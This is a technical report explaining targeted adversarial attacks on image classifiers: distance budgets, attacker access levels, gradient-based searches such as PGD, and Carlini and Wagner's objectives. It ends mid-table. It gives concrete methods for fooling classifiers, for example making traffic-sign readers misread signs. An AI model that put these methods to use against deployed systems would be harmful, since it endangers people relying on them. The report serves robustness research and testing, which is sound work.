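# Targeted adversarial examples: searching for inputs that a classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class

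## Classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The person making the change is called the attacker, even when they are a researcher testing their own model. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and name what is in it. For a targeted adversarial example, the attacker chooses beforehand which wrong output the model must give. For instance, stopping a model from recognising a school bus is an untargeted attack, while making it call the bus an ostrich is a targeted one. The true class of the unmodified input (school bus) is the source class, and the chosen wrong class (ostrich) is the target class.

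### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, for its brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The list is a vector, x, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, that space has 268,203 dimensions.

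A neural-network classifier is a function that turns this vector into one score for each class. The scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a picture the logits 5 for school bus, 3 for truck and 1 for ostrich. Softmax turns these into 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the prediction is school bus. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the prediction. A high probability does not guarantee a correct answer, because it reflects only how far one logit is above the others.

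A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The regions cover the entire input space, including the enormous part that looks like television static, because the classifier gives every input some class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal. The margin of one class over another is the first class's logit minus the second's. In the example, the margin of school bus over ostrich is 4. A change to the picture moves it into the ostrich region only if it brings that margin below zero and also raises the ostrich logit above the truck logit.

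### The gradient with respect to the input

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes. The training program measures the network's error on an example as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

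The procedure that computes gradients for the weights during training can also compute how fast the loss, or a logit, would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, because the input is part of the same calculation. These rates, one per pixel value, form the gradient with respect to the input. An attacker can use this gradient to adjust the image in the same way that training adjusts the weights, but with the weights held fixed.

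For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, the input gradient is simply the list of weights. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, derived it for a small neural network with one layer of hidden units between input and output. Their network has a single output g between 0 and 1. With δₖ for the activity of hidden unit k, wₖ for the weight from that unit to the output and vₖᵢ for the weight from input value i to the unit, the chain rule of calculus gives

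∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) × Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Each factor is the slope or the weight of one stage between the input value and the output. The method can fail when the network's prediction is highly confident, because g is then close to 0 or 1 and the factor g(1 − g) is close to zero. This makes the gradient so small that it barely helps the attacker choose how to change the input.

Following the gradient is much more effective than adding noise because it makes the effects of many small pixel changes add up. If a linear classifier for grey-scale images of 784 pixels has weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, moving each pixel by 0.03 in the direction its weight favours shifts the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 2.35. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.03 at random typically shifts the score by only about 0.08, because most of the changes cancel. Deep networks are not linear,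 but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured a similar gap on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness scale, left the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06 found by a search reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that many people had thought this flaw was peculiar to deep networks, although linear classifiers have it too.

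### Measuring a small change

This report uses the definition from Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Given an input x and a target class t that is not its correct class, a targeted adversarial example is another input x′ that the classifier assigns to t and that is close to x under some measure of distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) observes that getting a different output would be trivial if the new input did not have to resemble the old one. For example, one could replace a photograph of a bus with one of an ostrich, which the classifier would be right to label an ostrich.

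The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, δ. Three measures of its size are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, however much they changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values changed.

If the four pixels of a grey-scale image change by 0, 0, 0.3 and −0.4, then L0 is 2, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4. On larger images, the three measures can differ widely. The following table lists changes to a 784-pixel grey-scale image that all have the same L2 size.

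| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels move by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels move by about 0.036 each | 784 | 1 | 0.036 |

The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest change to the input allowed under the chosen measure. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value move by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the scale. Much smaller changes are sometimes enough. In what they call an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see.

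These distances are poor substitutes for human judgement. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a picture that is rotated or shifted very slightly. It looks the same to a person, but almost every pixel has a new value, so the distance is large. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, showed that L0 and L2 can both put two handwritten digits of different classes closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. One 7 and one 9 in that comparison are only 3.21 apart in L2, but their L-infinity distance is 0.996, nearly the full scale, so a change within a small L-infinity budget would never turn one into the other.

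*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether p-norm distances match human vision. People increased the strength of a change to a photograph until they could just notice it, and 42 participants passed the attention checks. If any p-norm matched human vision, changing the same number of colour values by the same amount would become noticeable at the same strength wherever the values were in the image. But the median participant noticed a change to 288 red values scattered over a picture of a cat at a strength of 62 levels, and a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at 37. L-infinity also failed separately, because it ignores how many values change, yet a small coloured rectangle on the cat became noticeable at 35 levels and a much larger one at 12. Participants could always compare the image with the original, which people usually cannot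 do in real life, so the thresholds are probably lower than they would be outside the experiment. This does not undermine the finding, which depends on the differences between thresholds.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that its perturbations of 8/255 scored 0.067 on average on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that gives identical images a score of zero. Cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it scored 0.074. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were altered picked out 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Visibility also depends on the attack method. In the same study, ten people chose the 20 most altered images from a set of 40, which came from four attacks with the same budget of 16/255.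 They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids the word "imperceptible" even for its smallest budget, 8/255.

Researchers still use these distances despite these problems, because they are easy to compute and allow attacks to be compared under the same rule. A budget of 8/255 also leaves a bus looking like a bus, so the label "ostrich" is wrong whether or not a careful observer could spot the change.

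### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs the network's weights to follow the input gradient, but may not have them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks into four levels of access, based on the information they use.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines this setting as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with less access can only send inputs and read the score for each class, but can still estimate the gradient from how the scores shift when the input changes slightly. With even less access, the attacker sees only the top label. Brendel and colleagues consider this the realistic case for products such as self-driving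 cars. It provides much less information for the search, since most small changes to an input leave the label unchanged.

At the last level, the attacker cannot query the system at all. They can only train or borrow another model, called the surrogate, make adversarial examples for it, and hope these also work on the real one. Examples that do are said to transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 samples, a fifth of the size of the original training set, and evaded the target classifiers only slightly less often than with full knowledge. The three levels without access to the weights are all called black-box, though Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to the idea that such an attacker knows nothing. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kinds of pictures it was trained on.

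### The history up to 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST dates the earliest known work to 1988 and the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Those filters were linear, with a weight for each word. The attacks disguised words that counted against a message and added words that counted in its favour, starting with the largest weights so that few words had to change and the message stayed readable.

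For some years, many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of their samples. Biggio and Roli attribute this low success rate to the attack, which was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for this one.

Biggio and colleagues used the gradient instead. Their program starts from a malicious file, computes the gradient of the classifier's score for maliciousness, takes a small step that lowers the score, and pulls the result back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance. The classifier's inputs were counts of keywords in the PDF file, and since removing parts of a PDF tends to break it, the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear classifier.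 Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because the search repeatedly reached flat regions where the gradient is close to zero. Adding a term that drew the file towards known harmless files moved the search out of these regions.

These classifiers had two classes, malicious and harmless, so an attacker had only one wrong class to aim for. Szegedy and colleagues studied networks with many more classes. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to find out what deep networks had learned, rather than to study security, and expected that an image would need visible changes to its background or to the shape of its objects before a network misclassified it. The changes needed were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images "adversarial examples" and reported finding one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

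*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes a search that starts with an image and a chosen label and looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output that label. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, assigns every altered picture to "ostrich, Struthio camelus". A blog post, *Breaking Neural Nets with Adversarial Examples* (2018), does the same with an Inception network. The network classifies a photograph of a school bus correctly with 95% confidence, but after a change that is hard to see, it classifies the photograph as an ostrich with more than 98% confidence. The person running the search chooses the label, which need not resemble anything in the picture.

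## How targeted and untargeted attacks differ

A targeted and an untargeted attack can start from the same picture, on the same classifier, with the same budget. They differ only in which outputs the attacker accepts as a success. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write both as one problem:

find the x′ closest to x for which C(x′) is in T

Here C(x′) is the class that the classifier assigns to x′, and T is the set of accepted outputs. For a targeted attack, T = {t}, where t is the target class. For an untargeted attack, T contains every class except the source class s. Many of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where a targeted attack has one accepted output and an untargeted attack has 999.

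### What follows from the definition

The target class is never the source class, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success. A classifier that labels a bus an ostrich has also failed to label it a bus. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026), a paper on classifiers of compiled program code, points out that the converse does not hold. If an attacker wants the bus labeled an ostrich and the classifier labels it a truck, the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

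The smallest change that lets an untargeted attack succeed on a picture is the smallest change needed to reach any of the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a bus needs an L2 change of at least 0.4 to be classified as a truck, 0.7 as a fire engine, 1.1 as an ostrich, and more than 1.1 as any other wrong class. The smallest untargeted change is then 0.4. If changes are limited to 0.5, an untargeted attack can succeed, but no attack can make the classifier label the picture an ostrich.

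This holds for the best possible changes, but a real search may not find them. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every class and keeping the closest result. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise trying both, because aiming at each wrong class sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack. Many untargeted attacks lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another class. With more than two classes these are different operations, and either may succeed where the other fails.

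### Which attack is stronger

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. This is true of control over the outcome, because an attacker who can make the classifier output any chosen class can also make it output a wrong one, while an attacker with only an untargeted method cannot choose which wrong class results. *Dual-Flow* (2025) calls targeted attacks more hazardous for this reason, and adds that they are usually harder to carry out.

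If "powerful" means likely to succeed, then untargeted attacks are more powerful than targeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They trained classifiers to recognise vegetable seeds, dishes of food and the programs that had generated artificial images, each at four image resolutions. For the most robust classifier at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much change as untargeted ones when averaged over target classes, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target class. Because these are squared quantities, the ratios in L2 distance are only about 1.5 to 2 on average and 1.7 to 2.5 for the hardest class.

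For a defender, ruling out untargeted adversarial examples within some budget is the stronger result, because it rules out targeted ones too. The failure of attacks on one particular target proves much less. In the bus example, a tester who allowed a budget of 0.5 and tried only "ostrich" would report no successes, even though that budget was large enough to reach "truck".

### Four goals, and images without a source class

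*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), by Papernot and colleagues, lists four goals that an attacker might have:

- Confidence reduction lowers the classifier's confidence in its answer, which may itself stay the same. In the earlier example with three classes, lowering the school bus logit from 5 to 3.5 would cut its probability from 86.7% to 59.2%, and the classifier would still answer "school bus".
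- Misclassification changes the answer to any class other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input, of whatever origin, that the classifier assigns to a chosen class.
- Source/target misclassification takes a specific existing input and makes the classifier assign it to a chosen class.

Misclassification is the untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner, and most papers since, call source/target misclassification a targeted attack. Confidence reduction cannot be defined by which classes the attacker accepts, because it concerns the classifier's probabilities and can succeed without changing the predicted class.

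The two goals with a target class are different, since "fooling images" meet only one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made these images with an evolutionary algorithm, a search that imitates mutation and selection. Their program kept the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image.

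On handwritten digits, the program started from random static and needed fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network assigned to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. People saw no digits in these images. The program did worse on photographs, where the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99% or more. When it built images from regular patterns, such as symmetries and repetitions, instead of independent pixels, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Some of these patterned images contained a hint of the target class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

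Dogs and cats were among the hardest classes to reach. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because ImageNet has so many breeds, and an image must score high for one breed and low for all similar ones. Their other suggestion is that the network was harder to fool because it had seen more training pictures of dogs and cats.

A fooling image has a target class but no source class, because the static it started from does not show anything. It also has no budget, since it does not have to resemble an original. An untargeted goal would be meaningless here, because the classifier always assigns some class and every class is wrong for a picture of static. Fooling images therefore achieve targeted misclassification as Papernot and colleagues define it, but they are not targeted adversarial examples by Carlini and Wagner's definition, which requires an original input close to the altered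 one.

### One image, one class or every image

Attackers usually compute a separate perturbation for each picture. If a paper reports that bus-to-ostrich attacks succeeded on 90% of bus pictures, this normally means that each of those pictures had its own perturbation. Finding a single perturbation that makes the classifier label any bus picture an ostrich is much harder, and finding one that works on any picture at all is harder still.

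*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes three scopes of targeted attack with one formula. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget such that C(x + δ) = t for most inputs x in a set. If the set contains one image, this is the ordinary targeted attack. If it contains the whole dataset, δ is a universal targeted perturbation. A set of all the images from one source class falls between the two.

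Their own attack works on a single source class and adds a further condition, that the perturbation should leave other classes alone. For example, it might make a car's classifier read "turn right ahead" signs as "turn left ahead" while it still reads speed limits correctly, so that nobody suspects an attack. The search minimises

L = Lₜ + α × Lₙₜ

The first term, Lₜ, covers images of the source class. It falls as the logit of the target class rises relative to that of their original class, but stops falling once the target leads by a set margin, so that these images do not dominate the search. The second term, Lₙₜ, covers images of all other classes and rises when the perturbation makes the classifier less confident in its original predictions for them. The weight α balances the two terms. Each of the 500 steps uses equal numbers of images from the source class and the other classes. The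 program averages their gradients, updates the shared perturbation and rescales it to an L-infinity budget of 15/255.

The table gives averages over ten randomly chosen class pairs for each dataset.

| Images | Classes | Classifier | Source-class images moved to the target | Other images moved to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | ResNet-20 | 81.7% | 24.7% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | VGG-16 | 86.7% | 1.2% |
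| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 10 | ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 26.6% |
| YCB (household objects) | 98 | ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 31.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 73.4% | 16.7% |

The attack was most selective on traffic signs. Benz and colleagues suspect that this is because pictures of the same sign vary little. On the other datasets, it moved between a sixth and a third of the images from outside the source class into the target class. On four of the ImageNet pairs, the attack without Lₙₜ, the term that protects those images, moved 98% of the source-class images and 74.5% of the others. With Lₙₜ, the figures were 80.5% and 17.9%. Raising α protects more of the other images, but the attack then moves fewer source-class images. In a test on CIFAR-10, an α of 0.1 gave 98% and 68.4%, and an α of 10 gave 29.4% and 5.1%.

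These figures probably understate the disturbance to other classes. The last column counts only images that ended up in the target class, so it would omit a speed-limit sign that the classifier now mistook for a third kind of sign.

### Two classes, similar classes and sentences

With only two classes, as in the earlier example of malicious PDF files, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because t is the only class other than s. The direction of the attack can still matter. Carlini and colleagues note that defenders may care only about malicious files that pass as benign, not benign files that the detector flags as malicious. They add that the change to the file need not be small, as long as the program still does its harm.

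When many classes are similar, the untargeted goal can be so easy to meet that success means little. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. It therefore targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

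Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common such near misses are. They made adversarial examples on one network, tested them on others, and collected 289,244 cases in which the second network also gave a wrong answer. In 71% of these cases, the wrong answer was among the network's five most likely classes for the unaltered picture. For pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6% of the wrong answers were other canines. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so an even spread of wrong answers over all classes would put about 13% there. The budget was 38/255, nearly five times the common 8/255, so even large changes mostly led to a neighbouring class. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack.

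Under the set definition, T can be any set of wrong classes, so an attacker doesn't have to choose between an untargeted attack and a single target class. For example, an attacker who wants to hide that a picture shows a dog can accept every class that is not a dog breed. This goal is harder to achieve than the untargeted one and easier than reaching a single class, and it fits many practical aims better than either.

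The same approach works for models whose output is not a class. For object detection and segmentation, which locate objects in an image, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who changes an object's outline to match a chosen shape. For a model that writes captions or transcribes speech, the narrowest target is one exact sentence, and the untargeted set is every sentence except the correct one. The untargeted goal is of little use here because one misspelt word would count as a success. But requiring an exact sentence may be stricter than the attacker needs. If the aim is to make a voice assistant open a door, any wording that triggers that action is enough. A paper on attacks against sentence outputs therefore has to specify exactly which outputs count as a success, because the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" are too imprecise.

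### When an answer counts as wrong

So far, the classifier has been right about the original picture, and the picture's true class has stayed the same. Neither is guaranteed.

If a classifier already mistakes a picture of a bus for a truck, an untargeted attack succeeds without changing the picture, and so does an attack with "truck" as its target. An attack that targets "ostrich" must still change the picture. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who may pick the easiest target needs no change for 20% of inputs. A success rate that includes such inputs mixes the effect of the attack with the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Researchers often leave such inputs out, but their rules vary. Ozbulak and colleagues used only pictures that all seven of their networks classified correctly. For each target class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues dropped the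 pictures that belonged to it or that the classifier already assigned to it, but kept those the classifier had mistaken for some other class.

A change can be large enough to alter the true class. Carlini and colleagues note that any attack with no limit on the size of the change should eventually succeed, if only by turning the input into a real member of another class. For handwritten digits, they report that the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9. If an attack turns a 7 into a real 9, a classifier that labels it "9" is correct, even though the attack reached its target class.

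Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature, which treat these cases differently. All three look at the classifier's answer for the altered input, C(x′), but compare it with different things:

- Prediction change: C(x′) differs from C(x), the classifier's answer for the original.
- Error region: C(x′) differs from the true class of x′.
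- Corrupted instance: C(x′) differs from the true class of x.

The table applies them to a handwritten 7.

| Original | After the attack | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as 7 | Still a 7, classified as 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misclassified as 1 | Left unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misclassified as 1 | Still a 7, now classified as 7 | Yes | No | No |
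| Classified as 7 | Now a real 9, classified as 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classified as 7 | Now a real 9, still classified as 7 | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original input correctly and the modification doesn't change the true class. Papers often assume both conditions. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for instance, describes an untargeted success as any class other than the correct one, but its formula requires any class other than the original prediction. An attack that corrects a misclassification therefore counts as a success under the formula. The set definition at the start of this section is the corrupted-instance version, because s is the true class of the unmodified input.

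For an accurate image classifier and small changes to the input, the choice of definition rarely matters, but Diochnos and colleagues give an example where it matters a great deal. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. The classifier has learned a rule of the same kind, but may check the wrong bits. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits and the learned rule checks 100. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, so the classifier looks robust by the prediction-change definition. However, six flips are always enough to make it wrong. The attacker sets the 5 bits of the true rule to 1, which makes "yes" the correct answer, while the classifier almost always still answers "no" because many of the other bits it checks are 0.

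At the other extreme, a classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but it can have many under the other two, since its answer changes whenever the true class does. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason, though it requires knowing the true class of every altered input. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) deals with the same problem for two-class linear models by separately counting "consistent" attacks, which leave the true class unchanged.

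The definitions also carry over to targeted attacks. Under the corrupted-instance definition, x must be a bus and the classifier must classify x′ as an ostrich. Under the error-region definition, according to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the attack is possible only if the classifier classifies some buses as ostriches. These buses need not be in any test set, but they must be among the possible inputs. A classifier could therefore misclassify many buses, and so be open to untargeted attacks, without having any adversarial examples for the pair bus to ostrich.

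## How a target class becomes an objective for search

For a targeted attack such as bus to ostrich, the exact problem is:

minimise the size of δ, such that C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for L2 distance, and Carlini and Wagner also posed it for L0 and L-infinity.

A search algorithm cannot use the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because it chooses its next step by comparing nearby inputs, and most of those have the same label. A change that moves the picture halfway to the ostrich region and one that moves it further away both leave the condition unmet, so the algorithm cannot tell which is better. The label's gradient is zero inside a decision region, where the label is constant, and undefined at the boundary, where the label jumps.

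Attackers therefore replace the condition with an objective, a number that varies smoothly with the pixels and falls as the classifier gets closer to outputting t. Many objectives fit this description, and the search moves in different directions depending on which one is used.

### A penalty in place of the condition

Szegedy and colleagues built their objective from the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. For a class i it is

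lossᵢ = −log(probability of class i)

This is zero when the classifier is certain of class i, and it grows as the probability falls. In the earlier example with three classes, "ostrich" had a probability of 1.6%, which gives it a loss of about 4.1. At a probability of 50% the loss would be 0.7. The search becomes

minimise c × (L2 size of δ)² + lossₜ(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

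A change that misses the target class now adds a penalty instead of being ruled out, and the constant c determines how much distance counts relative to that penalty. If c is very large, the best solution leaves the bus almost untouched and the classifier still labels it "school bus". If c is close to zero, distance hardly counts, so the picture is classified as an ostrich but changes more than necessary. No formula gives the right c in advance, so Szegedy and colleagues repeated the minimisation for different values, looking for the one that reached the target with the smallest change. For each value they used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients and can keep every pixel within upper and lower limits.

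This procedure finds a real adversarial example, but one with a smaller change may exist because a neural network's loss is not convex. If the loss were convex, meaning it had no separate valleys where a search could get stuck, the procedure would find the smallest possible change.

### Gradient-sign steps within a budget

A full minimisation for every value of c is slow. The alternative is to fix a budget beforehand, drop the distance term and lower the loss as far as the budget allows. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step. It was originally an untargeted attack, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set the targeted version beside it:

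untargeted: x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of lossₛ at x)

targeted: x′ = x − ε × sign(gradient of lossₜ at x)

The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so nearly every pixel value moves by the full budget. The untargeted step increases the loss for the source class, while the targeted step decreases the loss for the target class. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the same L-infinity budget would raise or lower it more. Because the loss is curved, the gradient at the starting picture is accurate only for small changes, and a single large step often fails to reach the target class.

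*Adversarial examples in the physical world* replaces the large step with many small ones. Each moves every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 and then computes the gradient afresh:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ − α × sign(gradient of lossₜ at xₙ))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. With a budget ε of 8 levels, a pixel that started at 250 may end anywhere from 242 to 255, since 255 is the top of the scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten for a budget of 8.

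Clipping is one case of projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. Under an L2 budget, projection shortens δ to length ε and keeps its direction. The general method, projected gradient descent (PGD), alternates a gradient step with a projection and often starts from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

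Small steps make an attack much more effective. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which classified about 78% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, and recorded how many pictures it still classified correctly after the attack. Their targeted attacks aimed at the least likely class.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, targeted | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
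| Many steps, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps, targeted | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A larger perturbation budget did not make the single-step search more effective, and the search was slightly less effective at 16 levels than at 8. Surprisingly, in the last two rows, the targeted search caused far more errors overall than the untargeted one. The table counts all wrong answers together, so it doesn't show how many pictures were assigned to the target class.

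### Three classes and two directions

An example small enough to work by hand shows where the difference between objectives comes from. Suppose an input has just two values, x₁ and x₂, which may take any size, and a classifier has three classes with these logits:

- s (the source class): 3
- a: 2 + x₁
- b: 2 × x₂

At the starting point (0, 0), the logits for s, a and b are 3, 2 and 0, so the classifier outputs s. The shortest path to class a runs along the x₁ axis, where 2 + x₁ exceeds 3 beyond a distance of 1. The shortest path to class b runs along the perpendicular x₂ axis, where 2x₂ exceeds 3 beyond a distance of 1.5.

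DeepFool, an untargeted attack, finds such distances by dividing each margin by the size of its gradient. Here that gives 1/1 for a and 3/2 for b. DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary and, because real boundaries are curved, repeats the calculation until the label changes. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, made it targeted by computing only the boundary between the source and the target, which avoids computing the gradients of all the other classes. They also added a minimum confidence. On a picture of a goose, DeepFool stopped as soon as "albatross" was ahead by 48.57% to 48.51%, after a change of 0.23%. The targeted version continued until "mongoose" reached 95.10%, with a change of 1.57%. Some of that extra change was due to the higher confidence rather than the more distant class.

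Cross-entropy leads to different directions from these. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give its gradient for any class y. With p for probabilities, z for logits and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input, it is

∇lossᵧ = −(1 − pᵧ)∇zᵧ + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all other classes i

In the example, softmax gives s, a and b probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The logit gradients are (1, 0) for a, (0, 2) for b, and (0, 0) for s, whose logit is constant. An untargeted search increases the loss of s by moving in the direction 0.259 × (1, 0) + 0.035 × (0, 2), or about (0.26, 0.07). This leads toward a, because the gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong class's logit gradient by the probability that class already has.

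A targeted search for b lowers the loss of b by moving in the direction 0.965 × (0, 2) − 0.259 × (1, 0), or about (−0.26, 1.93). This direction is almost at right angles to the untargeted one. Its small sideways component lowers the logit of a, which is unnecessary because a is already below s. A straight line in this direction would reach class b after a distance of 1.51 instead of 1.5.

The third option is to lower the margin by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds b's. At the start that class is s, so the objective is 3 − 2x₂ and the search moves along (0, 1), the shortest route. If a's logit overtook s's, the search would start lowering a's logit relative to b's instead.

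| Objective | First direction | Heads for |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cross-entropy of s | (0.26, 0.07) | a |
| Lower the cross-entropy of b | (−0.26, 1.93) | b, while lowering a |
| Lower the margin of the top other class over b | (0, 1) | b |

The picture, classifier and starting point are the same in every row, so the direction differs only because of the objective. A sign step then distorts the direction by turning (0.26, 0.07) into (1, 1), which changes x₁ and x₂ equally even though the x₂ component was much smaller. One untargeted sign step with a budget of 1.2 lands in class a. With a budget of 2.5, it lands in class b, because the logit of b grows twice as fast as that of a.

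### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

In 2016 most attacks used cross-entropy, and nobody had tested systematically whether it was a good choice. Carlini and Wagner, who were trying to break a defence called defensive distillation, compared seven objectives on handwritten digits and on small photographs. They moved the constant c to the other term:

minimise (size of δ) + c × f(x + δ)

A large c therefore puts more weight on reaching the target here, whereas in Szegedy and colleagues' version it puts more weight on staying close to the original. Each objective f was meant to be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs t.

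The table shows results for 1,000 handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes. In the formulas, m is the highest-scoring class other than t, and a plus sign after a bracket means negative values count as zero. Softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of this cut-off.

| Objective | Formula | Mean L2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | lossₜ − log 2 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | (pₘ − pₜ)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
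| f₃ | softplus(pₘ − pₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | (0.5 − pₜ)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
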